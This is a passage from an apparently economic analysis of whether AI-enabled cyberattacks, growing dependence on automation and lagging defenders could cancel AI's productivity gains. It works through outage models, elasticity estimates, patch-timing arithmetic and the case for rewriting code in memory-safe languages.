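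These losses could also occur together. If, over ten years, the yearly toll quadrupled as a share of output, software lost 50% of its value a year, and the economy faced a 2% yearly risk of permanently losing 10% of output, then output after ten years would be lower by about 1.4%, 1.0% and 2.0% respectively, or 4.3% in all. This is far more than Acemoglu's highest figure. It would remove most of Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain, leaving about 2%, and would remove a little under half of the gain from one extra point of growth a year. All three assumptions are pessimistic, and the total counts some losses twice because the yearly toll already includes the cost of replacing software after an attack.

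### Why automation may raise exposure

The cost data are too rough to show whether AI is raising total losses, and Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be favourable. The stronger reason to expect losses to grow faster than output is that each incident can disrupt more as more work is automated.

Employees at Saudi Aramco and Maersk could go back to paper, but a company that has automated the work and dismissed the people who did it cannot. Even if it keeps a few of them, they will get slower and less confident over years without practice.

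Economic models of automation tend to ignore that companies need people to take work back from machines during an outage. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that once machines take over a task, people never take it back, which is reasonable for a study of how economies change over decades.

Jones and Tonetti also explain why losing one task can be so costly. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that every task is essential and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited computing power still needs nurses. Weak links hold back the gains from AI because output is still limited by what machines cannot do. In a related essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because "damaging one link in the chain can be very costly". One of his examples is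 someone using AI to hack the financial system.

Losing most software could lower output far more than unlimited software would raise it. Software accounts for about 2% of American spending, and making all of it free would add only about 2% to GDP, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work. Baqaee and Farhi's formula for scarce inputs gives the same 2% gain for unlimited software if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At that elasticity, losing half of all software would lower output by 2%, losing 90% would lower it by 15%, and losing 99% would lower it by two thirds.

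The same formula can show how exposure might grow with automation. Korinek and colleagues also use an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose that every AI system in the country stops working, and that employees can still do some fraction of what AI normally does. Output during the outage would be

output = 1 ÷ (AI's share of tasks ÷ fraction employees can still do + 1 − AI's share of tasks)

| Share of tasks AI does | Fall in output if employees can do half of AI's work | Fall in output if they can do a tenth of it |
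|---|---|---|
| 4% (modest scenario) | 4% | 26% |
| 12% (substantial) | 11% | 52% |
| 30% (extreme) | 23% | 73% |

An outage therefore does much more damage if AI spreads and employees forget how to work without it. If AI's share of tasks grew from 4% to 30% while the fraction of those tasks employees could cover fell from a half to a tenth, a day without AI would reduce that day's output by 73% instead of 4%.

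But the benefits of AI on all the other days would grow too. In the modest scenario, where employees could cover half of AI's work, the country would have to go without AI for about 100 working days a year to lose all it had gained. In the extreme scenario, where they could cover only a tenth, it would take about 83 days. In this example, exposure grows slightly faster than the gain, which supports the premise that losses could take a rising share of output. Yet the country would still gain overall unless all its AI failed for about a third of the working year. Most real outages have affected one supplier for a few hours.

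The pessimists have a better argument based on timing. If tasks are weak links, the large gains arrive only after machines can do nearly everything, while an attacker can do harm as soon as one important system is vulnerable. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In an alternative where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Korinek and colleagues find that their three scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. Losses could therefore exceed gains for a few years, even if the gains are eventually far larger.

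Suppose AI adds 0.1 points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and so on, while cyber losses rise by 1% of output at the start and stay there. The country would be worse off for three years, break even in the fourth and be ahead from the fifth. A period like this would fit Krugman's forecast even if growth suffered no lasting damage.

In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Storm (2026) expects AI tools themselves to cause some of the losses. He argues that the net gain in productivity will be disappointing because the tools produce errors, security risks and brittle code, and firms have to pay people to supervise them. He cites a survey in which about 80% of 6,000 firms reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. This is consistent with what Carollo and colleagues found for the economy as a whole.

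His view of what AI can do is already out of date, however. In April 2026 he cited a test of real freelance projects, in which the best AI system completed only 2.5%. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Supervision and repairs are costs, but a forecast of AI's gains based on firms' actual output already includes them, so subtracting them would count them twice.

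### Whether defenders catch up

Losses can rise for a few years while defenders adjust, but they can cancel a decade of growth only if defenders keep falling further behind. Surnow reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Most of the damage from this change has probably already happened, even though the change looks like evidence that defenders are falling further behind.

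A company that takes 30 days to install a patch is already exposed for 28.5 of them, because attackers take only 1.5 days to start exploiting the flaw. If AI cut that delay to zero, the company would be exposed for all 30 days, only about 5% longer. Exposure now depends much more on how many flaws attackers find and how quickly companies install patches, and AI can help with both finding flaws and patching them.

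If defenders always trail attackers by six months, losses may rise to a higher share of output and then stay there. That share would keep rising only if the delay grew longer or each month of delay became more costly. Automation could make each month more costly by giving attackers more to disrupt.

Faster recovery could offset more frequent shutdowns. If AI triples the number of shutdowns but helps technicians restore systems in one week instead of three, the number of lost weeks stays the same. Having to visit each machine or wait for a new transformer limits how much faster recovery can get, but ordinary office systems could still be restored much faster.

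Rewriting old programs in newer programming languages could reduce the number of successful attacks. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it should not, and newer languages prevent most of them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in about five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in such languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Translating old code used to be too expensive for most companies, but AI makes it much cheaper.

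A company pays for a rewrite once and benefits for as long as it uses the program. If the work costs 1% of a year's output, spread over five years, and permanently lowers cyber losses by 0.2% of output, it pays for itself five years after it is finished. But the rewrite can introduce new bugs. Surnow adds that building secure products from the start slows development and raises costs, so some of the benefit of AI would go into making software safer instead of producing more software.

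The premise that defence fails is most plausible for small companies. According to Surnow, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos in the first two months after its release, and a later expansion to about 200 still favoured large multinationals. Even with access, small firms may lack the money and staff to use such a model. Surnow suggests that AI companies, or someone they trust, could scan a small firm's network for weaknesses without giving the firm the model.

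If small firms stay exposed, the growth rate itself could fall. Surnow expects security to become another barrier for new companies, especially in industries that handle sensitive data, and more of the market to go to large ones. Aghion and Bunel think something similar happened after about 2005, when the largest technology companies, which had at first raised productivity, grew dominant enough to discourage new competitors, and innovation slowed as a result. If the cost of security had the same effect, growth could slow even in years without a serious attack, and estimates of cyber damage would not include the loss. Nobody has measured how many companies fail to start for this reason.
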